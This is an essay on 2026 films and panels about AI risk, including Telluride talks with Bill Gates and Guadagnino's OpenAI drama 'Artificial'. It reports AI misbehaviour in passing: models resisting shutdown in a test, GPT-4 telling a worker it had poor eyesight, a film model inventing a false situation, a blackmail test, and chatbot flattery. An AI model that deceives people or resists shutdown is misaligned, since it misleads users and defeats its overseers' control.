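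TownLift's *AI or Not-AI, 2026 Sundance Film Festival films discuss AI's history* (2026) describes a packed theatre at *Ghost in the Machine*, where questions continued until staff ushered people out for the next film. Oddly, TownLift's reporter found Veatch's film the more hopeful of the two, because it considers how people might redirect technology towards global problems. The discussion may explain this. A speaker distinguished intelligence, which solves problems, from the wisdom to know which problems to solve, and this is a much gentler message than refusing AI. Viewers may also find a danger caused by people less discouraging than one nobody can switch off.

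In March the producers took *The AI Doc* to SXSW, where audiences had reacted badly to the reel two years earlier. SXSW for Agents' *The AI Panel* (2026) lists Kwan, Tremper and Becker for an hour-long panel on "the promise, the peril and what to do now". By then the festival was offering discussion of AI's dangers as an attraction in its own right. Sundance Collab later held an online session for filmmakers, *Spotlight Producers Diane Becker and Ted Tremper on Making THE AI DOC*, whose advertised topics included how to stay editorially independent of powerful interviewees.

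### A lecture with songs

Telluride, a small festival in the Colorado mountains, went further than either. It held two events on AI on Saturday 5 September 2026, and the fullest account is the Los Angeles Times' *AI anxiety comes to Telluride, with Bill Gates sounding the alarm*. The festival's director, Julie Huntsinger, opened the first by saying that Telluride normally avoids taking political sides and lets the programme speak for it. She then made an exception, telling a nearly full opera house, "AI is a threat." She granted that it might have good uses, but urged people to be vigilant, loving and kind, and to "stop this", adding a swear word. Some of the audience whooped.

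Huntsinger's position was more complicated than the whoops suggest. Telluride Inside's *Telluride Film Fest #53* (2026) lists Google, one of the companies in the AI race, among the festival's major sponsors, though this did not stop Huntsinger from speaking her mind. Google also paid for an event the day after her remarks, called "Filmmaking and Technology With Empathy: AI For Societal Benefit". It was about *Love, Rendered*, a short documentary by Liz Garbus in which filmmakers use AI, family photographs and other people's memories to recreate the moment an elderly couple met 70 years ago, as the husband loses his memory. Visitors could therefore hear AI described as a threat on Saturday and learn about a tender use of it on Sunday.

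"The Humanity Dilemma" was an hour-long lecture by Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology. Joy Mauthe, an artist and researcher, played the guitar and sang original songs about people and AI, and Andrei Matorin played the violin. The audience saw pictures behind them of ruined landscapes and poverty, and of Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Larry Ellison, the co-founder of the software company Oracle.

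Harris and Raskin argued that companies are building more powerful AI much faster than governments or the public can respond, and that people could eventually lose control of it. They also acknowledged the benefits. Raskin asked the audience to imagine having to reason about a nuclear weapon that could also cure cancer. The comparison is good because it explains why sensible people disagree about AI.

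The pictures are harder to defend because poverty and damaged landscapes are not evidence that an AI system would resist being switched off. They are present harms, and some of the damage may come from the data centres that AI needs. When a speaker talks about loss of control while the screen shows a wasteland, the audience makes a connection that the speaker has not argued for. Songs make this worse because people don't interrupt a performance to ask how one step follows from another.

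At the end Harris called for a pause in developing the most capable AI systems. This would not stop all AI development, so it could be one form of the middle path he recommends in *The AI Doc*, but it is much more specific than anything he asks for in the film. Then Mauthe led the audience in singing a refrain about the future being "still in our hands", which left little room for anyone who wasn't persuaded. The newspaper's reporter thought the moment could easily have been awkward, but many people in the room seemed to embrace it.

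### Gates, the aliens and HAL

A few hours later Harris and Raskin appeared again on a panel called "AI AI AI" in an open-air cinema in a park. The main attraction was Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft. The moderator was Joshua Oppenheimer, who had a short film in the festival and who made *The Act of Killing* (2012), a documentary in which Indonesian death-squad leaders re-enact their murders.

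Gates named five areas of concern: jobs, biotechnology, cyberattacks, psychosocial harms and whether people can keep control of the systems they build. The list usefully combines categories that films tend to keep apart. Psychosocial harms and effects on jobs are already happening to some extent. Biotechnology and cyberattacks are mainly concerns about misuse, and only the fifth concern is about loss of control. Gates, who has been obsessed with writing code since he was 13, said his worries had grown as AI got better at it, and that AI now wrote code better than he did. That comparison is more informative than most claims of the kind because he knows his own ability as a programmer.

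He was less careful when he asked whether this was the greatest problem humanity had ever faced and answered, "That is just a fact." His answer is a judgement that people who work on nuclear weapons or pandemics might dispute.

Oppenheimer or someone else on the panel then pressed him on whether developers should slow down until safety measures catch up. Gates said he would likely support a credible plan to slow AI, or even hold it "in stasis" for a time. His position had shifted somewhat since *Bill Gates opposes Elon Musk's call to pause new A.I. research* (Bove, 2023) reported that he was frightened of AI in the hands of "bad guys". But his offer was weaker than it sounded on stage. Ten days earlier, he had published an essay containing nearly the same sentence, and *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (Axios, 2026) quotes the one that followed it: "However, I don't think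 that's going to happen." He expected to need institutions, including an international body that borrows from nuclear inspections and aviation regulation, and possibly taxes on AI and robots. Harris wants a pause now, whereas Gates would back one if someone else came up with a workable plan.

They also had to deal with China, whose developers are close behind the American ones. Gates rejected the idea that this competition makes regulation impossible, saying China does not want cyberattacks, bioattacks or loss of control either. He added that in films about alien invasions, China and the United States suddenly cooperate, and "believe me, the aliens are here."

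Stephen Hawking and his co-authors compared AI to aliens who were still decades away. In International Business Times Australia's *Bill Gates Says 'The Aliens Are Here,' Urges US-China Cooperation*, Gates says they have arrived and describes them as a foreign intelligence whose motivations people can't understand. The comparison makes cooperation seem natural, but it also hides the fact that people build AI and make money from it. On stage, Harris remarked on the irony that humanity was creating these aliens itself, and Gates nodded.

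Screenwriters invented the cooperation in those films. International Business Times Australia contrasts it with the experience of Chris McGuire, who led US-China AI policy at the National Security Council under President Biden. McGuire agrees that the two countries share an interest in keeping dangerous models from being released. But he says that at a 2024 meeting, the Americans sent technical experts to explain the risks, while the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about American export controls on AI chips. He thinks China worries more about falling behind. His account comes from the American side, but it describes a real negotiation, which nobody on the Telluride stage did.

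Gates's other film comparison was to HAL. He said that a current AI system, if asked to shut down, might reply that it had taken the request under advisement but that other things it had read or been told to do outweighed it. Such a reply is closer to HAL in Arthur C. Clarke's novel than to Kubrick's emotional machine. It also roughly fits the shutdown test by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, although a plain instruction to allow shutdown worked on two of the three models that resisted shutdown most. Gates said "almost like HAL", but in the headline of Movieplayer.it's *2001* (2026), an article in Italian, this became the claim that, for Gates, *2001* is the closest thing to artificial intelligence.

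The audience interrupted twice. Once, while Gates was discussing the economic incentives behind AI, a man shouted that they were "everything that's wrong with America" and invoked Jesus Christ. Gates paused and said drily that, according to him, not everything was wrong with America. The man's complaint got lost in the anecdote, but he was objecting to the same incentives that Harris had blamed from the stage, so he may have agreed with the panel more than the laughter suggested.

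Gates said the next five years were critical and that a response could come too late if it took five or six years to start. Near the end, Harris offered the audience "momentum" instead of "naive optimism". He pointed to AI-industry employees calling for limits, and to Meta's agreement the week before to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 29 states that Facebook and Instagram had harmed young users. The settlement is evidence that American states can make a technology company pay, but it came after the harm, and Harris fears a loss of control that could not be remedied afterwards. Raskin suggested that President Trump's wish for a Nobel Peace Prize might persuade him to seek a pause with China, and Gates called the idea smart.

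That night the festival showed *2001* outdoors.

The panellists agreed on the main danger and disagreed only about whether a pause was practical. Veatch would have asked why a man whose old company has invested billions in OpenAI was the guest of honour, and a sceptic such as the philosopher David Thorstad would have asked why a system that benefits from power must pursue it.

### Where ChatGPT's percentages came from

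Oppenheimer told the audience that hours of preparation had left him "absolutely terrified". He had also asked ChatGPT to estimate the risks if the race towards more powerful AI continued with little regulation, and he read out the answer.

| Outcome | ChatGPT's estimate |
|---|---|
| Persistent dystopian outcomes for all humanity | 25 to 40 percent |
| A catastrophe on the scale of a civilisation | 5 to 15 percent |
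| Human extinction or permanent loss of human control | 5 to 10 percent |

"That's what AI thinks," he said. The Los Angeles Times does not report that anyone on stage asked where the numbers came from.

The figures are hard to interpret. If the three outcomes are separate, the chance of at least one of them is between 35 and 65 percent. If each includes the one below it, that chance is only 25 to 40 percent. The last row also combines loss of control with extinction. The figures have no time frame either, and a 10 percent chance over ten years is very different from a 10 percent chance over five hundred.

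The bigger problem is that the figures have no stated method. ChatGPT learned to predict text that includes many articles putting the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 or 10 percent, so it is likely to reply with such numbers. It can do this without listing the ways a catastrophe might happen or judging how probable each step is. It would write out its reasoning if asked, but this could easily be a justification made to fit numbers it had already given. Some newer systems work through a problem before answering or look things up, and their estimates might be better argued. An audience that hears only the percentages cannot tell how the system arrived at them.

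Oppenheimer also asked what would happen with "little regulation", which invites a gloomy answer. He could have checked how much the wording mattered by asking the question fifty times in different words. Extinction estimates ranging from 1 to 30 percent would have shown that the figure depended mostly on phrasing. Estimates all near 7 percent would have shown that ChatGPT was consistent, but not that it was right.

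The phrase "what AI thinks" also makes ChatGPT's answer sound like an admission. ChatGPT has no inside knowledge of what a future superintelligence would do. It learned about the subject from people, including those on the stage.

By comparison, the figure that Aaron Scher cited on TVW comes from the surveys that AI Impacts runs. For its 2023 survey, the group invited researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences, and 2,778 of them, about 15 percent, replied. The median answer to the question about the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5 percent. A different group of respondents answered a question that specified people's inability to control advanced AI as the cause. Their median was 10 percent, although this narrower event ought to be less likely.

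Anyone can read the survey's questions, see who answered and notice the inconsistency, which they can't do with ChatGPT's figure. But the survey figure still rests on guesses. Building AI does not make a person good at forecasting, nobody has a record of predicting extinctions, and researchers who worry about the subject may have been more willing to reply. The survey is a useful measure of what a known group of people believed in 2023, but it doesn't measure the danger.

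The survey's 5 and 10 percent match the ends of ChatGPT's range for extinction or loss of control. A listener who knew both might think two independent sources agreed. The chatbot was more likely repeating figures from articles about surveys like this one.

### After the film, away from the festivals

Most people who attended a discussion of an AI film in 2026 probably did so at a school, college or local cinema. Some organisers showed old films. High Country Press' *Boone Sunrise Rotary Invites the Public to a Free Viewing* (2026) announced a showing of *Colossus: The Forbin Project* in a North Carolina town, followed by a talk with a computer scientist and the head of a university English department. The invitation says that the computer "develops a mind of its own", but Colossus is frightening because it does what Forbin built it to do.

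The guests on panels about *The AI Doc* varied widely. In Newport, Rhode Island, the day before the film opened, newportFILM hosted two computer scientists, a business professor and a researcher from Data & Society, an institute that studies the social effects of technology. At Dartmouth College in New Hampshire on 28 May, Daniel Rockmore, a mathematician who had seen the film and wanted people to discuss it, chaired a panel of four faculty colleagues from philosophy, film and media studies, cognitive science and the study of human relations.

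Dartmouth reported that the panelists agreed the film included diverse voices but amplified the hype and anxiety that benefit AI companies. This is the distraction argument, and the evidence for it is weaker than their agreement suggests. Their criticisms of particular omissions were stronger. Susan Brison asked about the wealth inequality that the AI race is making worse. David Kraemer disliked the feeling that AI had "fallen out of the sky", because people build it and could agree on rules for it. His objection would also apply to Gates's comparison to aliens three months later. Thalia Wheatley said that intelligence requires knowing which patterns are important, as well as detecting them.

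Then a student about to graduate asked what to do about a job market that AI was changing. Roopika Risam replied that people often find jobs through relationships, and that she hears from students who ask a chatbot because they don't want to bother their professor or a friend. Wheatley recommended talking to people, ideally face to face, and said that AI is "100% affirming". Chatbots do sometimes disagree, but flattery is a real fault in them.

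This was sensible advice, but very different from the concerns of a film in which one interviewee expects "abrupt extermination". The panelists were scholars who study people, and they turned a film about machines into a discussion of human behavior. The drawback became clear at the end, when Brison said that AI is "not making us do things". That is a useful reminder for anyone who blames a chatbot for their own choices, or a company that blames the technology for its decisions, but it does not answer the loss-of-control argument.

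Piedmont, a wealthy small city next to Oakland, California, held a screening with a panel on 26 September. Piedmont Makers' *Will AI Save or End the World?* (2026) describes the panelists as experts who all live in Piedmont. They were Jeff Bleich, the chief legal officer of Anthropic; Marco Casalaina, who leads an AI futures team at Microsoft; and Clara Shih, whom the page lists as an executive at Meta. Piedmont Exedra's *AI doc screening, community talk moderated by Bloomberg's Emily Chang* instead describes Shih as an adviser to Meta and the founder of a foundation. All three panelists had ties to companies in the AI race, which the film blames for the danger.

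These people know things that Dartmouth's panel could not, such as how a company decides to release a model. But Roher's critics had complained that he let executives speak unchallenged, and this audience would hear from more of them after the film. Much depended on Chang, a technology journalist at Bloomberg. The organisers announced questions about whether AI is developing too quickly, which jobs will disappear, whether people can trust powerful systems, and how society can gain the benefits while managing the risks. These are reasonable questions for families with teenagers, whom the organisers encouraged to come, but none is about what Anthropic, Microsoft or Meta ought to do differently.

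Moderators sometimes end these discussions with a show of hands. If 150 people in an audience of 300 raised their hands for "worried" and 60 for "reassured", the result would be weak evidence. The audience is unusual, because attending in Piedmont meant donating $50 and giving up a Saturday evening. These people have just watched a film about whether AI might kill their children. They can see how their neighbours vote, and 90 of them don't vote. "Worried" could mean worried about extinction or about university admissions. The biggest problem is that nobody asked them before the film, so they may have arrived worried, and the panel may even have calmed them down.

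Organisers could easily measure how a film and its panel each affect the audience's views. They could hand out a card with the same two or three questions for people to answer privately before the film, after it and after the panel. Comparing the first two sets of answers would show the film's effect, and comparing the last two would show the panel's. This would be much better than a show of hands, but the results would apply only to people who attend such events. Without a similar group who saw a different film, some of the change might also come from answering the same questions three times.

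Insight on Business' *UWGB invites community to screening of 'The AI Doc'* announced a free showing at the University of Wisconsin-Green Bay on 28 October, followed by unscripted conversation at small tables instead of a discussion on stage. Students, business owners, local officials and neighbours would sit together. Paul Belanger, who directs the university's AI group, said the subject was too important to leave to a few people in Silicon Valley or on a stage. Faculty planned to join some of the tables. People could learn that the victim in Anthropic's blackmail test was invented if a faculty member at their table knew the details, but otherwise they would have only the film to go on.

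## Artificial: a feature film about the people at OpenAI, 2026

Sam Altman answered Daniel Roher's questions himself in *The AI Doc*, but the actor Andrew Garfield plays him in *Artificial*, a comic drama about Altman's company, OpenAI. The Italian director Luca Guadagnino, best known for *Call Me by Your Name* (2017), made it from a script by Simon Rich, a former writer for the comedy show *Saturday Night Live*. The story begins in Toronto in 2003, when the teenage Ilya Sutskever introduces himself to Geoffrey Hinton. It ends in November 2023, when OpenAI's board, which included Sutskever, fired Altman and took him back five days later.

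*Artificial* premiered at the New York Film Festival on 5 October 2026 and played in London on 11 October, but as of 4 December it has not opened in cinemas. The Indian Express (2026) reports an American release on 25 December and a wider release on 8 January 2027. Most people who have heard of the film know it from trailers, reviews and the story of the studio that refused to release it.

### Why Amazon let the film go

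That studio was Amazon MGM, which Amazon owns. Fortune (2025) relayed a report in June that the studio was hurrying *Artificial* towards production. Amazon knew the script before Guadagnino joined, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Luca Guadagnino's Sam Altman movie 'Artificial' was almost finished*, which draws on the trade paper *Variety*.

In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Paul's *Reel Trouble* reports that Amazon paid $15 billion at once and that the other $35 billion depends on certain conditions. The two companies had signed a $38 billion cloud computing deal the year before. On 19 June, with the film nearly complete, Amazon MGM dropped it. ABC Audio's *Luca Guadagnino's 'Artificial' will no longer be released by Amazon MGM Studios* (2026) quotes the studio's statement, which praises Guadagnino and says that the film "will be better served if it were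 released by a different studio", but Amazon did not explain why.

Amazon's reason for dropping the film is a matter of supposition. Cheng and Loving (2026), in *Amazon MGM Dumps a Sam Altman Biopic*, called the decision the starkest example of a technology giant putting business before creative freedom. The timing is consistent with that view, because Amazon had known for a year that the script was unkind to Altman, while the $50 billion was new.

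But a studio can also drop a film because of problems with the film itself. Exame's *'Artificial'* (2026) puts the budget at about $40 million and cites a *Vulture* report that the film had gone over budget, needed reshoots and turned out darker than the original script. *A24, Netflix, Warner Bros. and Focus Pass on Luca Guadagnino’s ‘Artificial’* (Ruimy, 2026) names four distributors that saw the film that week and turned it down, none of which had just invested $50 billion in OpenAI. Their refusals don't settle why the studio dropped it, because each distributor may have had its own reasons. A24 and OpenAI share an investor, Thrive Capital, and Focus Features had released *The AI Doc* to small audiences three months earlier. *Variety* also reported that test audiences had liked *Artificial*.

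According to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Insists He Had Nothing to Do With Amazon’s Decision*, Altman says he had no part in the decision, knows of nobody who did, and never spoke to Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, about the film. This may well be true, but it would not clear Amazon, because its executives could have guessed without being told that a new partner would dislike the film.

Guadagnino came closest to a confirmation in November, at a *Vanity Fair* discussion after a screening in Los Angeles. According to HeadTopics' *Sam Altman Is “Still Unknowable” to Andrew Garfield*, he said he had only good feelings towards his friends at Amazon and sort of understood the decision, since "conflict of interest is a big thing". He also gave Amazon credit for letting him look for another distributor when it could have written the film off. That counts against the headline of The Daily Beast's *Trumpy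 Billionaire Tried to Kill This Movie*, which blames Bezos personally. Nobody has produced evidence that Bezos made the decision, and a company that wanted to bury the film would be unlikely to have helped sell it.

Neon, the distributor of *Anora*, bought the worldwide rights to *Artificial* in late June, according to Screen Daily. Exame says Neon paid nothing upfront, while *Andrew Garfield as Sam Altman*, in The People's Movies, estimates the price at $20 million. Both reports could be right if Neon promised that much in marketing or later payments, but neither Neon nor the seller has published the terms.

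*Why a Movie About OpenAI’s Sam Altman Terrified Hollywood* (Esquire Singapore, 2026) describes *Artificial* as having been, for a while, the most notorious unreleased film in town. The affair gave the public a story about AI risk that they could follow without seeing the film. It fits Yann LeCun's worry about a few companies controlling information, since a company with a large stake in AI had declined to release a film about AI. Guadagnino hinted at this on Italian television in June when, according to the Greek magazine LiFO, he recalled that CBS cancelled *The Reagans* in 2003 after political pressure and a smaller channel showed it instead. Since Neon is showing *Artificial*, the episode is better evidence that a technology company may avoid a film than that it can suppress one.

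### Sutskever, Hinton and Altman

Rich became worried about AI long before he wrote the script. According to Cheshire's *NYFF 2026* (2026), he said at the question-and-answer session after the New York premiere that a childhood friend had warned him. In Il Giornale's *L’Ia che paura. “Artificial” illumina il suo lato buio*, Rich said that the friend had worked in the field since 2008, and that he himself had tried to raise the alarm in *Time*, *The New Yorker* and podcasts. When that didn't work, he tried an emotional route. Stuart Russell had reasoned in much the same way before *Slaughterbots*, although that film presents the danger through a product launch, while Rich's presents it through three men.

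The audience mainly follows Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, played by Yura Borisov. Neon is campaigning for Garfield as best *supporting* actor, according to Outlook India's *Luca Guadagnino Unfazed by Potential Sam Altman Backlash Over Artificial*. Sutskever believes that AI will defeat cancer and other diseases. He is awkward and earnest, and repeatedly explains that he is physically incapable of telling a lie, the Los Angeles Times reports. He is an odd guide for beginners because he understands the technology better than almost anyone else on screen, but he doesn't understand people, so the audience is a step ahead of him. In *Ex Machina*, Ava deceives Caleb and the viewer together, whereas anyone who followed the news in 2023 will watch Altman win Sutskever over and wait for Sutskever to notice.

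Mark Rylance plays Hinton, who teaches Sutskever and later works with him at Google. The A.V. Club's *Artificial doesn’t pull punches in its scathingly comic look at OpenAI’s origins* (2026) describes Hinton restraining Sutskever's ambition because he wants to know that a powerful system is safe before anyone builds it. This frustrates Sutskever, and Google doesn't share his vision. Altman then offers him money, encouragement and a company built around his ideas.

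Garfield's Altman tells each person what they want to hear, according to the *Deadline* review summarised in Infobae's *Primeras críticas de ‘Artificial’, la película de Luca Guadagnino sobre OpenIA* (2026). In the trailer released on 18 November, as The Indian Express describes it, Altman says he doesn't mind lying if it serves "a greater purpose". When colleagues complain about moving too fast, he replies that Elon Musk would get to artificial general intelligence much faster. He sips matcha and plays a game on his phone while people warn him. Gil (2026) concluded in *Elon Musk and Sam Altman Get Roasted in New 'Artificial' Trailer* that Guadagnino was not softening his criticism.

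The AI itself has one important scene. According to Infobae, OpenAI's models advance from answering questions to acting like people, until one of them invents a false situation to solve a problem. Sutskever is appalled and says he had thought AI could be like human beings, "but better, not worse". The Daily Beast's reviewer sees the film's Altman, a liar who cares only about his own survival, as the perfect reflection of this deceitful AI, and praises Guadagnino for not overemphasising the resemblance.

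The parallel between the model and its boss uses a person to show something that happens inside a computer, but viewers could easily conclude that the model lies because its boss does. Researchers who worry about misalignment would say that training can produce a deceptive system even if everyone involved is honest. The script supports that view, since the man who built the model cannot lie.

### What the film gains and loses by leaving out the forecast

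Reviewers broadly agree that the science matters less in the film than the people. The A.V. Club says the science "plays second fiddle to the human drama", and L'Unione Sarda's review says Guadagnino keeps the development of the technology in the background. Cheshire writes that the film "doesn't predict anything", neither utopia nor dystopia.

Guadagnino gains a lot from this. Unlike an AI catastrophe, the firing of Altman happened, and actors can play it. The film also makes no forecast that events could prove wrong. Cheshire thinks viewers who know nothing about AI will follow the story, although he warns that the fast dialogue sometimes overwhelms them with jargon. Since the film's machine has no body, voice or feelings to speak of, the film is unlikely to leave viewers thinking that only a conscious robot could be dangerous.

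Viewers of the film must take the danger on trust. Suppose Altman wants to release a model in November and Sutskever wants six more months of tests. Altman is reckless if the model could do serious harm, but if the worst it can do is invent an excuse, he is only impatient and Sutskever is holding up a useful product. A viewer can't judge who is right without some idea of how likely serious harm is, and why. The film's evidence is that Sutskever, a clever and likeable man, is frightened. Viewers who share David Thorstad's doubts about the loss-of-control argument will find nothing in the film that addresses those doubts.

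The festival and some critics have supplied a forecast of disaster anyway. The festival's synopsis, reproduced in Awards Radar (2026), promises a "headlong plunge into our doomsday moment". Its artistic director, Dennis Lim, spoke of "the AI precipice" in a statement quoted in The A.V. Club's *Luca Guadagnino's Artificial will make world premiere at NYFF*. Filmweb's *Pierwsze reakcje na "Artificial" Luki Guadagnino* (2026) collects critics' first posts. In them, the journalist Jada Yuan calls the film a horror comedy about the destruction of humanity "in real time", and Joshua Rothkopf finds its vision as scary as that of *Colossus: The Forbin Project*. The Los Angeles Times takes the film to suggest that a "tech-pocalypse" is near, the opposite of Cheshire's reading. The difference probably comes from the film's mood. Damon Albarn's score sounded like a funeral dirge to the A.V. Club's reviewer,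 and music can make viewers expect a disaster that no character has explained.

Screen Anarchy's *New York 2026 Review* (2026) went further and said that nearly everyone agrees AI can easily destroy humanity in the near future. Experts do not agree on that. The film never argues for the claim, and a reviewer who thinks experts already accept it is unlikely to notice.

### How the makers prepared

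Rylance was the only actor who met the person he plays. Borisov had already decided not to meet Sutskever when Guadagnino suggested that the cast keep away from the real people. Borisov watched Sutskever's speeches and read his Instagram posts, then caught himself copying Sutskever's walk and stopped. He told the Los Angeles Times that this "isn't a documentary or a parody" and that he needed his own interpretation. Veja's *Andrew Garfield diz que Sam Altman, CEO da OpenIA, parecia “incrivelmente fantástico”* reports that Garfield studied Altman for about three months through videos, photographs and talks.

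In Los Angeles, Monica Barbaro, who plays OpenAI's technology chief Mira Murati, said that consultants who had left OpenAI told the cast what sort of jokes their colleagues made. These consultants could correct details that no outsider would know. But people who leave a company after a quarrel may remember it less kindly than those who stay, and Barbaro described help with behaviour rather than with events. She also said she had inferred some of Murati's values from how private Murati is, which is weak evidence.

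Guadagnino told Il Giornale that a team of lawyers checked every line because the film portrays people with billions of dollars to spend on lawsuits, and that "we resisted the temptation of fiction". Legal checking helps protect living people from damaging lies, but it does much less to stop a screenwriter from moving a speech by seven years, because a lawsuit over that would have little chance of succeeding.

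The table compares reviewers' descriptions of scenes with the public record. The descriptions come from Infobae, The Daily Beast, The A.V. Club and TheWrap.

| In the film | In the public record | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Sutskever studies a paper by Hinton and soon returns with an understanding that took Hinton five years | Hinton has told nearly the same story in interviews | Little, if Hinton remembers it correctly |
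| In 2012 Hinton and Sutskever auction their AI, and a bid of $20 million arrives within five seconds | Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers* (2021) describes an auction by email, with an hour for each new bid. The company had a third founder, Alex Krizhevsky | Condensed |
| At Google, Hinton holds Sutskever back for the sake of safety | Hinton said in 2023 that until recently he had thought AI smarter than people was at least 30 to 50 years away | Caution apparently moved earlier |
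| Sutskever wins over Altman and Musk at a dinner with the words "Feel the AGI!" | *The Atlantic* reported this as his refrain at OpenAI and as a chant at its 2022 party | Moved by about seven years |
| Musk leaves because progress is too slow | OpenAI said in 2018 that he was avoiding a conflict with his work at Tesla, and later that he had wanted control. Musk accuses OpenAI of betraying its non-profit purpose | Disputed |
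| Altman walks into an underground bunker lined with guns | Altman rejects the scene. In 2016 he told *The New Yorker* that he kept guns, gold and gas masks in case of disaster | Apparently exaggerated |

The lying model also has a likely source. In March 2023 OpenAI published a test in which GPT-4 needed a person to solve a picture puzzle of the kind that keeps bots off websites. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had poor eyesight. In the trailer, Altman insists that ChatGPT did not lie and slams the laptop shut. If the scene comes from the GPT-4 test, Rich has Altman try to deny something that OpenAI itself made public.

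Most of these changes do little harm, but the change to Hinton matters more. Hinton spent decades making neural networks work, and by his own account he realised late how soon they might become dangerous. Having him give the warnings from the start makes the danger look obvious all along, so greed seems the only explanation for why anybody went ahead. The true story is more useful to an audience because it shows that a careful and decent man was surprised.

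### Five days in November 2023

The Daily Beast gives the fullest account of how Guadagnino stages the crisis. In the film, Sutskever persuades the board to fire Altman for deceptive and dangerous practices and replace him with Murati as chief executive. Altman's return then seems depressingly inevitable, and only Sutskever takes until the end to see that good intentions are no match for greed and ego.

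The film's outline of events is right. On Friday 17 November, the board announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and put Murati in charge. By Sunday night, after she sided with Altman, the directors had replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, offered Altman a job. According to L'Unione Sarda, investors and more than 700 employees, nearly the whole staff, put pressure on the board. The employees threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft. He was back in his post by Wednesday.

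The reasons for the firing are less clear than the film makes them. The board did not mention safety or speed, and Shear said publicly that it had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. In March 2024, lawyers OpenAI had hired to investigate blamed a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of their findings. Two months later, Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to fire Altman, said on a podcast that he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes several times, and that the directors had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter.

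Safety played a part in the dispute, but mainly because the directors felt they could not rely on what Altman told them about it. This is duller than a fight over caution and speed, but perhaps more important, because a board can't control a company if it gets bad information. Guadagnino told Il Giornale that Altman knew Sutskever was right about the dangers and pursued profit anyway, but no public document could establish what Altman privately believed.

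The real Sutskever is also harder to admire than Borisov's. In October 2025 he testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had written a 52-page memo at the request of the outside directors, accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. Much of its evidence came from Murati. He sent the memo as a disappearing email and did not show it to Altman, because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away. He also said he had been waiting until Altman's allies no longer had a majority on the board. None of this was lying, but a man without guile would not have schemed this way.

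Sutskever did not lead the effort to remove Altman alone. Three outside directors voted with him, and on a board of six they needed all four votes for a majority. The following Monday, he wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions, and he signed the employees' letter demanding Altman's return, as Murati did. This reversal is the most interesting thing the film's hero did, but the Daily Beast does not mention it, so audiences will have to wait until Christmas to see whether Guadagnino includes it.

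Altman's return was also less certain at the time than it looks now. According to Sutskever's testimony, the directors spent part of that weekend discussing a merger with Anthropic that would have put Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in charge of both companies. Guadagnino's version is a better tragedy, but it leaves viewers with the impression that nobody could have stopped Altman, which is an odd message for a film meant as a warning.

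### What Altman and the others have said

Altman told *Vanity Fair* that before he saw the trailer, he was walking to get coffee near his house when he came upon cameras and a man dressed exactly like him, with the same backpack. He waved. He thinks Garfield has captured his walk and mannerisms, but said of the filmmakers, "I don't think they're going for accuracy", and expects them to get other things right "at least accidentally". Exame reports that he told *Politico*'s podcast he hoped the film would be fun.

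The joke is a good defence because it lets him dismiss a long list of accusations by correcting one scene involving guns. Mark Zuckerberg made a similar joke in 2010, when he said that *The Social Network*, David Fincher's film about the founding of Facebook, had got his shirts and fleeces right. But he also named larger errors, including a girlfriend who never existed and the idea that he built Facebook to meet girls.

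The other people portrayed have said little in public. According to Outlook India, Guadagnino told *Vulture* that some of them "indirectly approached" him, but he did not engage with them and would not name them. That protected his independence, but he lost the chance to hear if a scene was wrong. Borisov hopes that Sutskever will like the portrayal if he ever sees it.

Garfield has been harsher about Altman than one might expect. At the New York premiere he recalled seeing Altman testify to Congress and thinking he seemed honest, open and in favour of regulation, "and then you learn more" about him. In The Playlist's *Andrew Garfield, Who Plays Sam Altman In ‘Artificial,’ Says OpenAI/Tech Is Doing* (2026), he accuses the technology industry of damaging the soul of humanity. In Los Angeles he marvelled that Altman could sleep at night, but he also admitted that Altman was still "unknowable"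 to him, which fits poorly with the first remark.

Barbaro asked the host, *Vanity Fair* editor Mark Guiducci, about the magazine's recent decision to publish a prominent feature on Altman. He replied that a picture in a magazine is not a trophy, and that he would take the photograph if it got him the interview. Roher's critics had similarly complained about his access to chief executives.

### Whose fault is it?

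The headline of Ryan (2026), *In 'Artificial,' Luca Guadagnino Thinks We Are All Pretty Much Screwed*, ends with "And Here's The Guy Who Did It". The A.V. Club calls Garfield's Altman a Bond villain. Garfield told the podcast *SmartLess* that he hoped the film wasn't "villainising anyone" (quoted in PinkNews, *Andrew Garfield 'really scared' of backlash to playing Sam Altman*, 2026). Cheshire doesn't think the film is an indictment, though he describes the character as a "quasi-sociopath". If many viewers come away with the message of Ryan's headline, the film will have taught them that the problem is Sam Altman and that replacing him with someone nicer would solve it.

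The careers of people who left OpenAI are strong evidence against that lesson. Amodei left in 2020 over differences about its direction and founded Anthropic, which now competes with OpenAI. Sutskever left in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence. Murati left a few months later and founded Thinking Machines Lab. All three had seen the problem firsthand, and each responded by starting another AI company. They may run their companies more carefully than Altman runs his, but they also need investors, chips and staff, and they worry about rivals getting ahead. Jacob Coxon, whose warning Cheshire says made the premiere feel eerily timely, had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and was speaking about the whole industry.

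It is also hard to attribute the 700 signatures to Altman's charm. Employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the deal was in danger while he was out. Some of them surely admired him, but even those who disliked him had a good financial reason to sign.

Guadagnino includes the race. Altman uses Musk's speed as his excuse, and Infobae says the story treats getting there first as a matter of a company's survival. But audiences see more of Musk than of any other competitor, and several reviewers found Ike Barinholtz's portrayal too broad. Screen Anarchy compared the writing to a television sketch, and Cheshire thought the performance almost didn't work. The competition frightened serious people into decisions they disliked, and a comic Musk conveys this poorly because viewers will assume that a sensible person could ignore him.

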